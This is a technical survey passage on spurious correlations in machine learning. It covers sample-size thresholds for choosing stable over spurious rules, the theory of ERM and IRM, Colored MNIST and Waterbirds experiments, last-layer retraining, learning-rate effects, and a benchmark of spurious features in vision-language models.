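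Here the agent again infers the hidden weather, using its own history as clues. It needs to do this only if the best action differs between places. When a passer-by is wearing shorts, the ice cream seller should open the stall in the sunnier place, where 77% of such people buy, and stay at home in the cloudier one, where 38% do. If a failed sale cost 0.25 instead of 1, opening would be profitable in both places, and the seller could do equally well without knowing which place it was.

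## How the number of examples decides between a stable rule and a spurious one

Suppose the mixture of environments stays fixed and only the number of training examples, $n$, grows. Exceptions keep the same share of the data, but their number rises with $n$. A counting model, with made-up numbers and an idealised learner, illustrates when this could change which rule a learner picks.

The learner must reproduce every training label and picks the shortest way to write them all down. A spurious rule gives the wrong label for a share $e$ of the examples. A stable rule gives the wrong label for a share $d$ and takes $K$ more bits to describe. With either rule, the learner memorises each wrong label at a cost of $b$ bits. The spurious rule then costs $ben$ bits and the stable rule $K + bdn$, so the stable rule is cheaper once

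$$n > \frac{K}{b(e-d)}$$

Take $K$ = 1,000,000, $b$ = 10 and $e$ = 1%. If the stable rule is never wrong, the threshold is 10 million examples. A dataset of that size has 100,000 exceptions to the spurious rule, and memorising them takes exactly as much information as describing the stable rule. If the stable rule is wrong for 0.5% of the examples, the threshold is 20 million. If $d$ is at least as large as $e$, no number of examples is enough to favour the stable rule. This is the case in the usual coloured-digit test, where shape is wrong for 25% of the training examples and colour for only 15%.

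When $d$ is zero, only the number of exceptions matters. If they made up 0.1% of the data instead of 1%, the learner would need 100 million examples, but the number of exceptions at the threshold would still be 100,000. (In practice $b$ varies a little. Marking which examples are exceptions takes about 8 bits each if they make up 1% of the data and about 11 bits each at 0.1%.)

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, give a formal version that replaces errors with log loss. A model $p$ costs its own description length $L(p)$ plus, for each example, the extra bits $D(p)$ it needs compared with the true probabilities. The ideal learner minimises $L(p) + nD(p)$. Setting the costs of the two rules equal gives the threshold

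$$N_{\min} = \frac{L(p_{\text{stable}}) - L(p_{\text{spurious}})}{D(p_{\text{spurious}}) - D(p_{\text{stable}})}$$

A model needs more examples to favor the stable rule over the spurious one when the stable rule is more complicated. More diverse training environments can reduce the number needed, because they make the spurious rule less accurate on the pooled data.

### Using both rules at once

In the counting model, the learner must choose one rule, but a network can use both. Suppose the spurious rule is wrong for 1% of the examples and the stable rule for 0.5%, and their mistakes are independent. Encoding the labels takes about 0.045 bits per example with the stable rule alone and about 0.014 bits with both. Over 20 million examples, the spurious rule saves about 620,000 bits, so an ideal compressor keeps it unless describing the rule takes more bits than that. When the rules disagree,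 the predicted label follows the stable one, but with only 67% confidence.

By the same reasoning, the "never" in the counting model is too strong. Even if the stable rule is wrong for 2% of the examples, twice as often as the spurious one, the stable feature still helps to show where the spurious rule fails, so a large enough dataset can make a network learn it. But when the two rules disagree, the spurious rule is right two thirds of the time, so it decides the label.

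Marty and colleagues consider a third model, which infers the environment from cues in the input and uses whatever correlation holds there. It has the lowest loss on the training mixture but may fail in a new environment. Its advantage over the stable model is $I(Y;S \mid C)$ bits per example, with $S$ standing for all those cues, so it becomes the cheapest model above

$$N_{\max} = \frac{\text{extra bits needed to describe the cues}}{I(Y;S \mid C)}$$

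If the cues take a million bits to describe and save 0.41 bits per example, $N_{\max}$ is about 2.4 million examples. If they save 0.025 bits per example, $N_{\max}$ is 40 million. Between $N_{\min}$ and $N_{\max}$, the learner relies only on the stable feature, and beyond $N_{\max}$, more data makes the learner less robust. If the cues save no bits, there is no upper limit.

To test this, Marty and colleagues added two kinds of cue to handwritten digits: a colour, which is easy to learn, and watermarks, which a network has to memorise from a bank of random patterns. They report that networks moved from one feature to another in the same order as an ideal compressor. That supports the account on a task where they controlled each feature's complexity, but nobody knows the value of $K$ for photographs.

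*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* derives a related result for ordinary regression with a penalty on large weights. It measures a model's reliance on the background by changing an input's core feature, keeping its background, and checking whether the output still follows the original label. The paper proves a trade-off between this reliance and the test loss on data from the training distribution.

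### Label noise and the size of the weights

In linear models with more parameters than examples, gradient descent tends toward the solution with the smallest weight norm, a measure of the weights' overall size, among all those that fit the training data. Networks don't minimise bits directly, but in these models the norm takes the place of description length.

Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, use this to study label noise. In their setting, the stable features separate the two classes perfectly until someone flips a random share $\eta$ of the labels. The spurious features match the original label for a share $p$ of the examples, and a large number of irrelevant inputs lets the model memorise whatever the features get wrong. Let $\|u_C\|^2$ be the squared norm that a classifier needs on the stable features, $\|u_S\|^2$ the squared norm that a rival classifier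 needs on the spurious ones, and $m$ the average cost of memorising one example. With high probability, the stable classifier has the larger total norm if

$$\|u_C\|^2 - \|u_S\|^2 \ge n(1-p)(1-2\eta)\,m$$

This is the counting model with the norm gap in place of $K$ and $m$ in place of $b$. The stable rule is wrong for a share $d = \eta$ of the noisy labels. The spurious rule is wrong for a share $e = (1-p)(1-\eta) + p\eta$, so $e - d = (1-p)(1-2\eta)$.

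Label noise makes each exception less informative. On ordinary examples, a flipped label hurts both rules equally. On an exception, the stable rule matches the recorded label unless that label was flipped, in which case the spurious rule matches it instead. With the earlier ratio $K/b$ = 100,000 and 1% exceptions, the threshold rises from 10 million examples without noise to 12.5 million at 10% noise, 20 million at 25% and 50 million at 40%. Halving the share of exceptions would double each threshold.

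Qiao and Low conclude that more data can gradually undo the harm from both noise and spurious correlation. In a simulation with 1,000 examples, about 1% of them exceptions, a classifier trained on clean labels was almost always right on new exceptions. The error on new exceptions rose steeply when Qiao and Low added label noise, and fell again when they added examples.

The conclusion depends on the norm gap growing more slowly than $n$. If the gap grew in proportion to $n$, both sides of the condition would grow together, and more data would never change whether it holds. The theorem also compares only a purely stable classifier with a purely spurious one.

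Qiao and Low confirmed on real photographs that label noise does harm, but not that methods designed for invariance do better. They divided Waterbirds into two environments with slightly different shares of exceptions. Flipping 10% of the labels lowered worst-group accuracy from 81.5% to 64.6% for ERM and from 78.5% to 63.3% for IRM. They suggest that pretraining limits memorisation and that the spurious features in such datasets may not be much easier to learn than the stable ones.

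### Memorising exceptions

*An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) analyses a stable feature that is noisier than the spurious one. The stable feature equals the label, $+1$ or $-1$, plus noise with a variance of at least 1, so it has the wrong sign for at least 16% of the examples. The spurious feature has very little noise and disagrees with the label in at most one example in 2,001. The model also receives many inputs of pure noise, so it can memorise an example by putting weight on that example's noise, which barely affects its predictions for any other example.

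They prove that some classifier without the stable feature fits all the training data with a squared norm of at most a constant plus a term proportional to the number of exceptions. Every classifier that ignores the spurious feature needs a squared norm at least proportional to $n$, because it has to memorise a fixed share of all the examples. If the share of exceptions stays fixed, both bounds grow in proportion to $n$, so collecting more of the same data doesn't favour the stable feature. This corresponds to the case in which $d$ exceeds $e$.

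Under these conditions, an overparameterised model, one with enough parameters to fit every training example, has a worst-group error of at least two thirds. A small model without the noise inputs can stay below one quarter if it is trained with reweighting, which gives every group the same total weight in the loss. Reweighting doesn't help the large model because, once a linear classifier can fit every example, training leads to the same maximum-margin solution whatever the weights on the examples. This solution keeps the closest training example as far as possible from the decision boundary.

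Sagawa and colleagues found the same pattern in photographs. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, they used reweighting to train networks to recognise blond hair, which is much rarer among the men. The narrowest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%. Networks wide enough to fit every training example had a lower average error, but their worst-group error exceeded 60%. On Waterbirds, the best small model had a worst-group error of 26.6% and the best overparameterised one 42.4%. Without reweighting, worst-group error was high at every size, so a smaller model isn't enough alone.

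Simulations varied the two causes separately. When the groups were equally large, a larger model did better in the worst group than any small one. Increasing the model's size also stopped hurting performance in that group when the spurious features were less informative than the stable ones.

According to the analysis, deleting ordinary examples should make the stable feature easier to use, because the model has less to memorise. Sagawa and colleagues cut every group to the size of the smallest, which left 3.4% of CelebA and 4.6% of Waterbirds. A large network trained on the reduced CelebA set had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small model trained on all the data. Their average errors were almost equal (11.1% and 11.3%).

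The reduced Waterbirds set has about 220 images, about 110 of them exceptions. The full set has 240 exceptions, so deleting data more than halved their number but raised their share from 5% to 50%. Large models did better on the worst group after this change, so the share of exceptions mattered more than their number here.

In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) choose which training examples to keep without knowing the groups. They train one model to pick up the spurious feature and a second to learn what the first missed. For Waterbirds, they use the two models' losses to score how hard each example's background and bird are to learn. Ordinary ERM training on the 10% of the dataset they selected raised worst-group accuracy by 11.33%.

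### Geometric and statistical skews

When the stable feature is noisy, using the spurious one can improve a model's accuracy. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, ask why models use the spurious feature even when accuracy doesn't require it. They consider only tasks in which a linear classifier on the stable features could be right every time and those features have the same distribution in every environment. The spurious feature takes only two values and, given the label, is independent of the stable ones.

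In the simplest such task, the stable feature always equals the label and the spurious feature usually does. The maximum-margin classifier then ignores the spurious feature as long as each class has at least one example where that feature differs from the label, however rare such examples are.

Unlike in this toy task, a classifier needs larger weights to fit more examples when the data are real images. Nagarajan and colleagues measured this on handwritten digits and small photographs. They suspect, but don't prove, that larger samples contain more rare and difficult images.

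These growing norms produce what they call a geometric skew. A classifier can fit all the examples with the stable features, using weights $w_{\text{all}}$. It can also let the spurious feature handle the ordinary examples and use the stable features to fit only the exceptions, which takes smaller weights, $w_{\text{exc}}$. The second option has the smaller norm if exceptions are rare. With $r = \|w_{\text{exc}}\| / \|w_{\text{all}}\|$ and a spurious feature of $\pm 1$, the maximum-margin classifier gives the spurious feature a weight $w_S$ of

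$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w_S \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1$$

The spurious feature's weight $w_S$ is at least 0.8 if $r = 0.01$ and at most 0.11 if $r = 0.9$. The training examples closest to the decision boundary have a score of 1 in favour of the correct class, and reversing the spurious feature lowers an ordinary example's score by $2w_S$. A weight above 0.5 is therefore enough to misclassify some ordinary examples.

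How the norm grows with the number of examples determines whether $n$ or the share of exceptions controls this skew. If the norm grew with the square root of $n$, 1% exceptions would give $r = 0.1$ for any $n$, and only a larger share would reduce the skew. If the growth levelled off, the two norms would approach each other as $n$ increased, and the skew would fade. The theorem takes the norms as given, so it doesn't establish which case applies.

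The second mechanism, the statistical skew, depends on the share of exceptions and on training time. In the simplest task, let $a$ be the part of the score that comes from the stable feature and $s$ the part that comes from the spurious one, which agrees with the label for a share $p$ of the examples. The exponential loss, which behaves much like log loss here, is

$$p\,e^{-(a+s)} + (1-p)\,e^{-(a-s)}$$

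For any fixed $a$, the loss is lowest at $s = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 1.1 for 10% exceptions and 2.3 for 1%. Training pushes $s$ toward this value while $a$ keeps growing, but only logarithmically in the training time $t$, so the ratio $s/a$ shrinks like $1/\ln t$. Halving the ratio late in training requires roughly squaring the training time, for example from a thousand steps to a million. Nagarajan and colleagues prove matching upper and lower bounds on the rate in $t$ for all their easy tasks without a geometric skew, and neither bound contains $n$.

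They separated the two skews by duplicating images. They made copies of each image with helpful and misleading values of the spurious feature, then added more of the helpful copies until these outnumbered the misleading ones ten to one. Copies don't change which classifiers fit the data, so they add no geometric skew. On small photographs, this enlarged the dataset from 50,000 to 455,000 examples, all from the same 5,000 originals. The network trained on the larger set was more vulnerable to changes in the spurious feature.

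### Learning the spurious feature first

Recent theory gives more attention to the order in which networks learn features. Fazla and Hashemi analyse very wide networks and assign a strength $\beta_S$ to the spurious feature and $\beta_C$ to the stable one. Early in training, the spurious feature dominates if

$$\beta_S(2p - 1) > \beta_C$$

where $p$ is again the share of ordinary examples. With 5% exceptions, the spurious feature has to be about 1.11 times as strong as the stable one. With 25%, it has to be twice as strong. The number of examples doesn't appear in the condition, but the result covers only the start of training.

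Learning a feature early can have lasting effects. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, study inputs with $D$ coordinates, each $+1$ or $-1$. The label depends on whether the first two coordinates differ, and neither predicts it alone. The third coordinate agrees with the label except on a share $\lambda$ of the examples. Training a two-layer network uses fresh examples at every step, so memorising them doesn't help.

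Earlier work showed that, without the third coordinate, a number of examples only slightly more than proportional to $D$ is enough to learn the stable rule. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that, with the third coordinate, this number is not enough if $\lambda$ shrinks faster than $1/\log D$. In that case, as $D$ grows, accuracy tends to 100% on ordinary examples and to 0% on exceptions. The network's weights on the spurious coordinate grow exponentially at first, and the network soon classifies nearly all ordinary examples with high confidence. Those examples then have little influence on further updates, and the stable feature stops developing.

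The counting model would predict the opposite here, because the stable rule is never wrong and the number of exceptions to the spurious rule can grow almost as fast as $D$. But gradient descent changes the weights step by step and doesn't compare finished rules. In one version of the theorem, the network is trained on far more examples at each step and still fails to learn the stable rule within the same number of steps.

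For a constant $\lambda$, LaBonte and Muthukumar offer only preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the stable rule and keeps the spurious one in a separate group of neurons. Qiu, Kuang and Goel saw the same outcome in their artificial data.

### When interpolation rules out invariance

So far the learner has not known which environment each example came from. Even with that knowledge, it can fail if it insists on interpolation. Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, prove this for inputs of the form

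$$x = y\,\mu_C + y\,\theta\,\mu_S + \text{noise}$$

where the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, $\mu_C$ is the stable direction and $\mu_S$ is the spurious direction, at right angles to it. The number $\theta$ describes the environment and can lie anywhere from $-1$ to $1$. The training data come from two environments, one of them with $\theta = 1$. A classifier's robust error is its highest error over all values of $\theta$.

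For suitable signal strengths and enough input dimensions, three statements hold together with high probability. The classifier that uses only $\mu_C$ fits all the training data and has a robust error close to zero. An algorithm that doesn't interpolate can find a classifier almost as good. But any learning rule that fits every training example with a given positive margin, however small, has a robust error of at least one half.

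The proof has three steps:

1. The learner knows $\mu_C$ and $\mu_S$ only through the training data. In a space with many more dimensions than examples, any part of the classifier that isn't a combination of training examples is almost certain to be nearly at right angles to both directions. Only the weights on the training examples matter.
2. The noise in different examples is also nearly at right angles. To fit the examples from the first environment with a margin, the classifier has to give them a substantial total weight.
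3. Those examples all contain $\mu_S$ at full strength, so the classifier does too. If it relies on $\mu_S$ at least as much as on $\mu_C$, some value of $\theta$ cancels the stable signal and leaves it guessing.

A good interpolating classifier exists, but the learner can't tell it apart from the bad ones.

The algorithm that succeeds splits the data from each environment in half. It fits one classifier per environment on the first halves. It then uses the second halves to choose only the two weights for combining these classifiers, with the constraint that positive examples have the same average score in both environments. If $\theta$ is 1 in one environment and 0.5 in the other, the weights $-0.5$ and $1$ cancel the spurious signal and keep half of the stable one. Retraining only a network's last layer on separate data has a similar two-stage form.

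The theorem covers any sample sizes above 65 per environment, but it doesn't rule out that more data can help. In the construction, the number of dimensions grows at least with the square of $n$, so ten times as many examples would require at least a hundred times as many dimensions. Both signals also get weaker as $n$ grows. In a fixed problem, a growing dataset eventually leaves the range that the theorem covers.

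Wald and colleagues also show that the IRMv1 penalty favours large margins when the model can separate the training data. Qiao and Low found that a strong penalty kept IRM from memorising noisy labels on coloured digits, even after 20,000 training steps. Their formula for the penalty's effect on a single example allows both results, although they seem to conflict. With $\lambda = 100$, training lowers the probability of the given label when it is between about 50% and 78%. Above that, training raises it faster than ERM would. The penalty can therefore keep a model from memorising a label, but it favours larger margins once the label's probability is above that range.

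### How many examples ERM and IRM need

*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) compares the two methods for different kinds of shift. Its main results assume squared error and a finite list of $H$ candidate models that includes the right one. The numbers of examples below are enough with probability $1 - \delta$. Here $L$ and $L'$ are upper limits on the loss and on its derivative in the IRM penalty, $\nu$ is the excess risk one accepts, and $\epsilon$ is the tolerance on the penalty.

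| Kind of shift | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $\frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\log\frac{2H}{\delta}$ | $\max\left\{\frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\log\frac{4H}{\delta},\ \frac{16L'^4}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{2}{\delta}\right\}$ |
| Inputs include effects of the label, or a hidden confounder links them to it | No number is enough | $\frac{16L'^4}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{2H}{\delta}$ |

Under covariate shift, ERM and IRM need about the same number of examples to approach the same stable rule. With a million candidate models, $L = 1$, $\nu = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, ERM needs about 1.40 million examples and IRM needs about 1.46 million, if IRM's second term is smaller. The result assumes that every environment covers all possible inputs, so it doesn't apply to a training set with no cows on sand.

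In the second row, ERM still converges with more data, but to a rule that uses the spurious feature. IRM approaches the stable rule if there are enough sufficiently different environments. The formula guarantees that the learned coefficients are within $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ of the stable ones, so halving the guaranteed distance requires 16 times as many examples. The number of environments must also grow in proportion to the number of inputs for linear models, and to its cube for degree-three polynomials. An early version of the paper had an error in the proof for linear models, which the current version corrects without changing these findings.

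Ahuja and colleagues compared ERM and IRM on four versions of the coloured digits, with 1,000 to 60,000 training examples. In the covariate-shift version, they kept the labels clean and created the correlation by selecting which combinations of digit and colour to include. ERM and IRM did about equally well. In the other three versions, a quarter of the labels were wrong, and colour depended on the label, on whether the label was wrong, or on a mixture of the two. ERM did poorly in all three at every training set size. When colour depended only on whether the label was wrong, ERM's test error was about 70%, while IRM's was 45%, which is only slightly better than guessing.

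## Controlled experiments with planted correlations

An experimenter can measure how much a model relies on a spurious feature by planting one, such as colour, in the data. The experimenter sets how often the feature agrees with the label in training, then changes that share in the test data. Before training anything, the experimenter can calculate what a model would score if it used only the planted feature, or if it ignored it. Nobody can do this for ordinary photographs, because nobody knows all the correlations in them. However, planted features are few and simple, so a method that removes one known colour may not work on hundreds of overlapping background cues.

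### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues introduced the usual coloured-digit test, Colored MNIST, in 2019. They made it from handwritten digits in three steps:

1. Give the digits 0 to 4 the label 0 and the digits 5 to 9 the label 1.
2. Flip each label with a probability of 25%.
3. Colour the digit red or green to match the label after the flip, but use the wrong colour for 20% of the images in one training environment, 10% in the other and 90% in the test environment.

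The colour follows the flipped label, so it carries information about the flips that the shape doesn't. But using both features can't raise training accuracy above the 85% that colour reaches alone. When the two disagree, colour is right 65% of the time, so the most accurate choice is to go with colour.

The measured accuracies are averages over ten runs:

| Model | Training environments | Test environment |
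|---|---|---|
| Colour only (calculated) | 85% | 10% |
| Shape only (calculated) | 75% | 75% |
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

ERM scored above 85% in training, so the network must have memorised some of the labels. IRM's training accuracy was 16.6 points lower than ERM's, but its test accuracy was 49.8 points higher.

The grey images, a control that is possible only because the colour was planted, show how well the same kind of network does without colour. IRM scored about six points below this control at test. Its accuracy also fell by 3.9 points between training and test, compared with half a point for the control, so it probably still used colour a little. Arjovsky and colleagues found that IRM's outputs were least invariant at the extremes, where the network was most confident. They suspect there were too few examples there to estimate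 the differences between environments.

IRM's success here doesn't show that its definition of invariance is the right one. A method enforcing separation would match the distribution of outputs across environments among examples with the same label. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that such a method could in principle solve the task equally well, because the mix of digits and the frequency of the labels are the same in every environment.

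### How tuning affects the result

According to *Fishr* (2021), which presents another method for out-of-distribution generalisation, the IRM settings came from a random search over 50 trials. The search selected a penalty weight $\lambda$ of about 91,257, applied only after 190 warm-up steps. The strength of the penalty and the data used to compare the trials therefore matter a great deal.

Kamath and colleagues tested the second choice. On the original task, IRMv1 had a much lower test loss than ERM. But if they had picked the model by its performance in the training environments, its test loss would have been notably higher than that of a model that always outputs zero, which ignores colour and everything else in the input.

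In the experiments with 1,000 to 60,000 coloured digits, Ahuja and colleagues chose $\lambda$ using held-out data from the training environments, but they considered only four values, from 10,000 to 100,000. Because none of these penalties was weak, they couldn't have selected a model close to ERM. Their choice of values therefore supplied some of the information missing from the validation data. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021) addresses this problem by reporting separate results for models tuned on data from the training environments and models tuned on data from the test environment.

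*Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (2024) reports that increasing $\lambda$ on the original task improved the model's calibration in the test environment. A larger $\lambda$ made IRMv1 depend more on colour in the other example, but that example had fewer flipped labels and a less reliable colour. The effect of the penalty depends on how well each feature predicts the label.

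A low penalty on the training data doesn't prove invariance either. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) compares methods that reduced the penalty about equally in the training environments but differed notably in test performance. The composition of the training environments also affects accuracy. *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* (2023) reports that IRM lost more accuracy when classes, digits and colours were unbalanced.

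### The order in which ERM learns features

IRMv1 can fail without the 190 warm-up steps. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, analyse a small convolutional network whose inputs contain a stable feature, a spurious feature and noise. They prove that ERM learns both features. If the spurious feature agrees with the label more often on average than the stable feature does, its weight grows more at every step.

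Early in training on Colored MNIST, when the network's outputs are close to zero, each feature's weight grows in proportion to how much more often the feature agrees with the label than disagrees. This difference is 0.70 for colour and 0.50 for shape, so colour's weight grows 1.4 times as fast. In a model with the best possible probabilities for the pooled data, colour would raise or lower the log-odds by 1.73 and shape by 1.10. Shape would therefore affect the model's confidence, but the predicted label would always follow colour.

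Chen and colleagues also prove that the network learns neither feature if training starts with a heavy IRMv1 penalty. The penalty is zero for a network that always outputs zero, and it keeps the network close to that state. If ERM has already learned both features, the next IRMv1 step increases the weight on the stable feature and reduces the weight on the spurious one. But if ERM has barely learned the stable feature, the step reduces its weight further. The ERM warm-up therefore matters because IRMv1 selects among features that ERM has already learned.

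Chen and colleagues ran experiments that separate learning a feature from relying on it. They took networks that had learned their features either by ERM or by FeAT, a method they propose, then froze those features and trained only a new classifier on top. FeAT splits the training set into examples the current network gets right and those it gets wrong. It then trains the network to do better on the second group while keeping its accuracy on the first. On Colored MNIST, a network that has learned colour misclassifies the images that break the usual link between colour and label, so FeAT pushes it to learn shape.

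| How the network learned its features | Test accuracy, classifier trained by ERM | Test accuracy, classifier trained by IRMv1 |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 12.4% | 59.8% |
| FeAT | 17.3% | 70.6% |

Each row uses one set of features, yet the choice of classifier changes test accuracy by about 50 points. ERM's features contained enough information about shape for a classifier to do much better than chance, but a classifier trained by ERM still relied on colour. Better features also helped, bringing IRMv1 within about 1.4 points of the best reference model. When IRMv1 could also change ERM's features, it reached 67.3%, which supports the 2019 result.

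ERM can fail even when shape is a more reliable signal than colour, so the older explanation, that it fails because colour is more accurate, is incomplete. Chen and colleagues also used probabilities that Kamath and colleagues had chosen to make shape more reliable. With these probabilities, an ideal learner would follow shape and score 90% in every environment. ERM scored 73.1% at test, while the reference model scored 86.6%. Nagarajan and colleagues had already shown that ERM can use a spurious feature even when a simple stable one would be enough.

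### Retraining the last layer on Waterbirds

The Waterbirds networks from 2022 had already shown the same difference between learning a feature and relying on it, since they recognised the bird but classified by the background. Only 5% of the training images are exceptions to the usual pairing of bird and background, but each kind of bird appears equally often on land and water in the validation and test sets, according to *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023).

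Kirichenko and colleagues found that a network's score for a Waterbirds image is roughly the sum of its scores for the bird and the background. This explains how the background can override the bird, and suggests that changing the weights on the two should be enough to correct the error.

Their method, deep feature reweighting, first trains the whole network by ERM on all the training data. It then replaces the last layer with a new one, fitted to a small set in which all groups are the same size, and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. To use more of the available data, they fit the new layer on ten random balanced subsets and average the weights.

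They applied the method to Waterbirds and to three datasets with naturally occurring correlations. The task in CelebA is to identify hair colour in portraits, in MultiNLI to decide whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another, and in CivilComments to decide whether an online comment is toxic.

| Dataset | Spurious feature | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, new last layer | Average, ERM | Average, new last layer |
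|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | Gender | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | Words such as "no" and "never" | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | Mentions of groups such as Muslims or women | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The averages weight each group by its share of the training set, so they estimate in-distribution accuracy, which fell on all four datasets. A perfect bird detector would lose no accuracy by ignoring the background, so the 3.9-point drop on Waterbirds suggests that the background had helped the network classify birds it couldn't recognise reliably.

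Group DRO, which gives more weight to the worst-performing group throughout training, reached worst-group accuracies of 69.9% to 91.4% on these datasets. It scored three points higher than deep feature reweighting on MultiNLI, and the two were within two points of each other on the rest. Group DRO requires group labels for every training example, while deep feature reweighting requires them only for the validation set, though someone still has to identify the spurious feature and label it.

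How well retraining the last layer works depends on whether the network has already learned the stable feature. In tests on stacked images of an easy digit and a harder picture, when the training data had no exceptions to the planted correlation, the retrained layer failed on one of the three datasets, where the harder picture was a car or a truck. When 1% or 5% of the examples were exceptions, it did almost as well as possible on all three. A small share of exceptions can be enough for a network to learn a stable feature, even if the network doesn't rely on that feature before retraining.

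Kirichenko and colleagues also tried to make an ImageNet network rely more on shape. On images whose shape and texture suggest different classes, 21.4% of the original network's decisions matched the shape. Reweighting the network's existing features, by retraining its last layer on images without their original texture, raised this to 34.0%. Training a whole network on such images, so that it could learn new features, raised it to 81.4%. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 76.0% for the original network to 65.1% with the new last layer and 60.3% for the network trained entirely on the altered images.

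### Larger steps during training

Changing how a network trains can also affect how much it relies on spurious features, without group labels. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) varied the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. They kept the rate constant during each run and usually trained until the network fitted all the training data.

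Their tests included digits in ten colours and pairs of digits in which the brighter one was misleading. In both, 2.5% of the examples were exceptions to the planted correlation. In two harder datasets, made partly or wholly from small colour photographs, 10% were exceptions. The test data did not contain the planted correlation. Higher learning rates led to higher test accuracy across datasets and types of network, up to the point where training broke down. Worst-group accuracy also rose on CelebA and Waterbirds, where the researchers used a larger network pretrained on ImageNet. Their plots rescale each measure to its own range, so a steep curve doesn't necessarily mean a large gain.

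The proposed explanation is that large training steps make the network's weights and output scores grow quickly, so it becomes very confident in its answers. Once it has learned the spurious feature, its mistakes on examples where that feature is misleading then produce a large loss.

Suppose that 2.5% of the examples are exceptions and a two-class network follows only the spurious feature, with the same log-odds score for every example. The exceptions' influence on training grows with that score:

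| Score in favour of the spurious feature | Exceptions' share of the total loss | Exceptions' share of the pressure to change the scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 7% |
| 3 | 62% | 34% |
| 5 | 95% | 79% |

High confidence effectively gives the exceptions more weight in training. With a small learning rate, the network can keep the spurious feature and slowly memorise the exceptions instead.

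Barsbey and colleagues found that test accuracy was closely correlated with the largest share of a batch's loss that came from exceptions at any point in training. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, since changing the learning rate also affects many other things. They say they don't have a complete explanation.

This need not conflict with the theorem of LaBonte and Muthukumar, in which high confidence on ordinary examples stops the stable feature from developing. Their theorem concerns exceptions that become rarer as the inputs get larger. If exceptions made up 0.1% of the data in the example above instead of 2.5%, they would account for only 13% of the pressure at a score of 5. The benefit of large steps should therefore depend on how many exceptions each update includes.

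The results partly support the 2022 conclusion about the last layer. Networks trained with small and large learning rates can both fit the training data while relying on different features. But Barsbey and colleagues also found that higher learning rates made the internal features respond more to the true class, so ordinary training can go wrong in those features as well as in the last layer.

They found signs of the same effect on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, three standard image datasets, without planting any correlations. At higher learning rates, background pixels had less estimated influence on the model's answer. These estimates are indirect evidence, because nobody knows the true contribution of each pixel.

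### Spurious features in vision-language models

Vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, learn from huge and varied collections. Experimenters can't control which correlations those collections contain, but they can plant a misleading feature in the test images. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *Escaping the SpuriVerse* to build a test with 124 kinds of spurious correlation.

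The researchers started with 11,225 multiple-choice questions that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had answered wrongly. GPT-4o attributed 1,717 of these errors to spurious features, and human reviewers agreed in 194 cases. For example, an umbrella might lead a model to answer "rainy" despite visible sunlight. For each of the 194 cases, the researchers generated ten images with the suspected feature and ten without it. They kept a case if at least one of three models did at least 30 percentage points worse when the feature was present.

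They then tested 15 models released in 2025 or earlier. On the 124 original questions, the models scored between 15.3% and 37.9%, while random guessing would score 40.7%. On the generated images with the spurious feature, they scored between 23.4% and 51.5%. Their scores on ordinary questions from the same sources ranged from 64.0% to 85.5%.

The scores on the original questions make the problem look worse than it is, because GPT-4o had failed all of them and other models may tend to make similar mistakes. The generated images were also selected. The results show that these models were still vulnerable to spurious features after training on very large collections, but they don't measure how often such errors occur in normal use.

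Prompting corrected some of the errors without any training. When Yang and colleagues told GPT-4o to first describe possible spurious features and then answer without relying on them, its accuracy on the original questions rose from 16.1% to 41.9%, while its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 80.5% to 78.6%.

They also fine-tuned two smaller models, meaning that they trained them further on a small, chosen set. They kept some kinds of spurious correlation out of this set and used them for testing:

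| Fine-tuning data | Llama, unseen kinds | Llama, ordinary questions | Qwen, unseen kinds | Qwen, ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6% | 73.4% | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Ordinary questions | 48.8% | 71.2% | 34.4% | 79.8% |
| Original spurious cases | 59.2% | 66.5% | 45.6% | 81.4% |
| Generated spurious cases | 80.0% | 56.8% | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Generated cases and ordinary questions | 71.2% | 64.7% | 64.8% | 74.5% |

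Fine-tuning on generated cases roughly doubled accuracy on unseen kinds. Fine-tuning on an equally large set of ordinary questions helped Llama only a little and Qwen not at all, so the gain came from the type of examples rather than their number. The test on unseen kinds used only about 25 questions at a time, so one answer changes the score by about four points. The largest gains are much too big to be noise, but some of the smaller differences could be noise.

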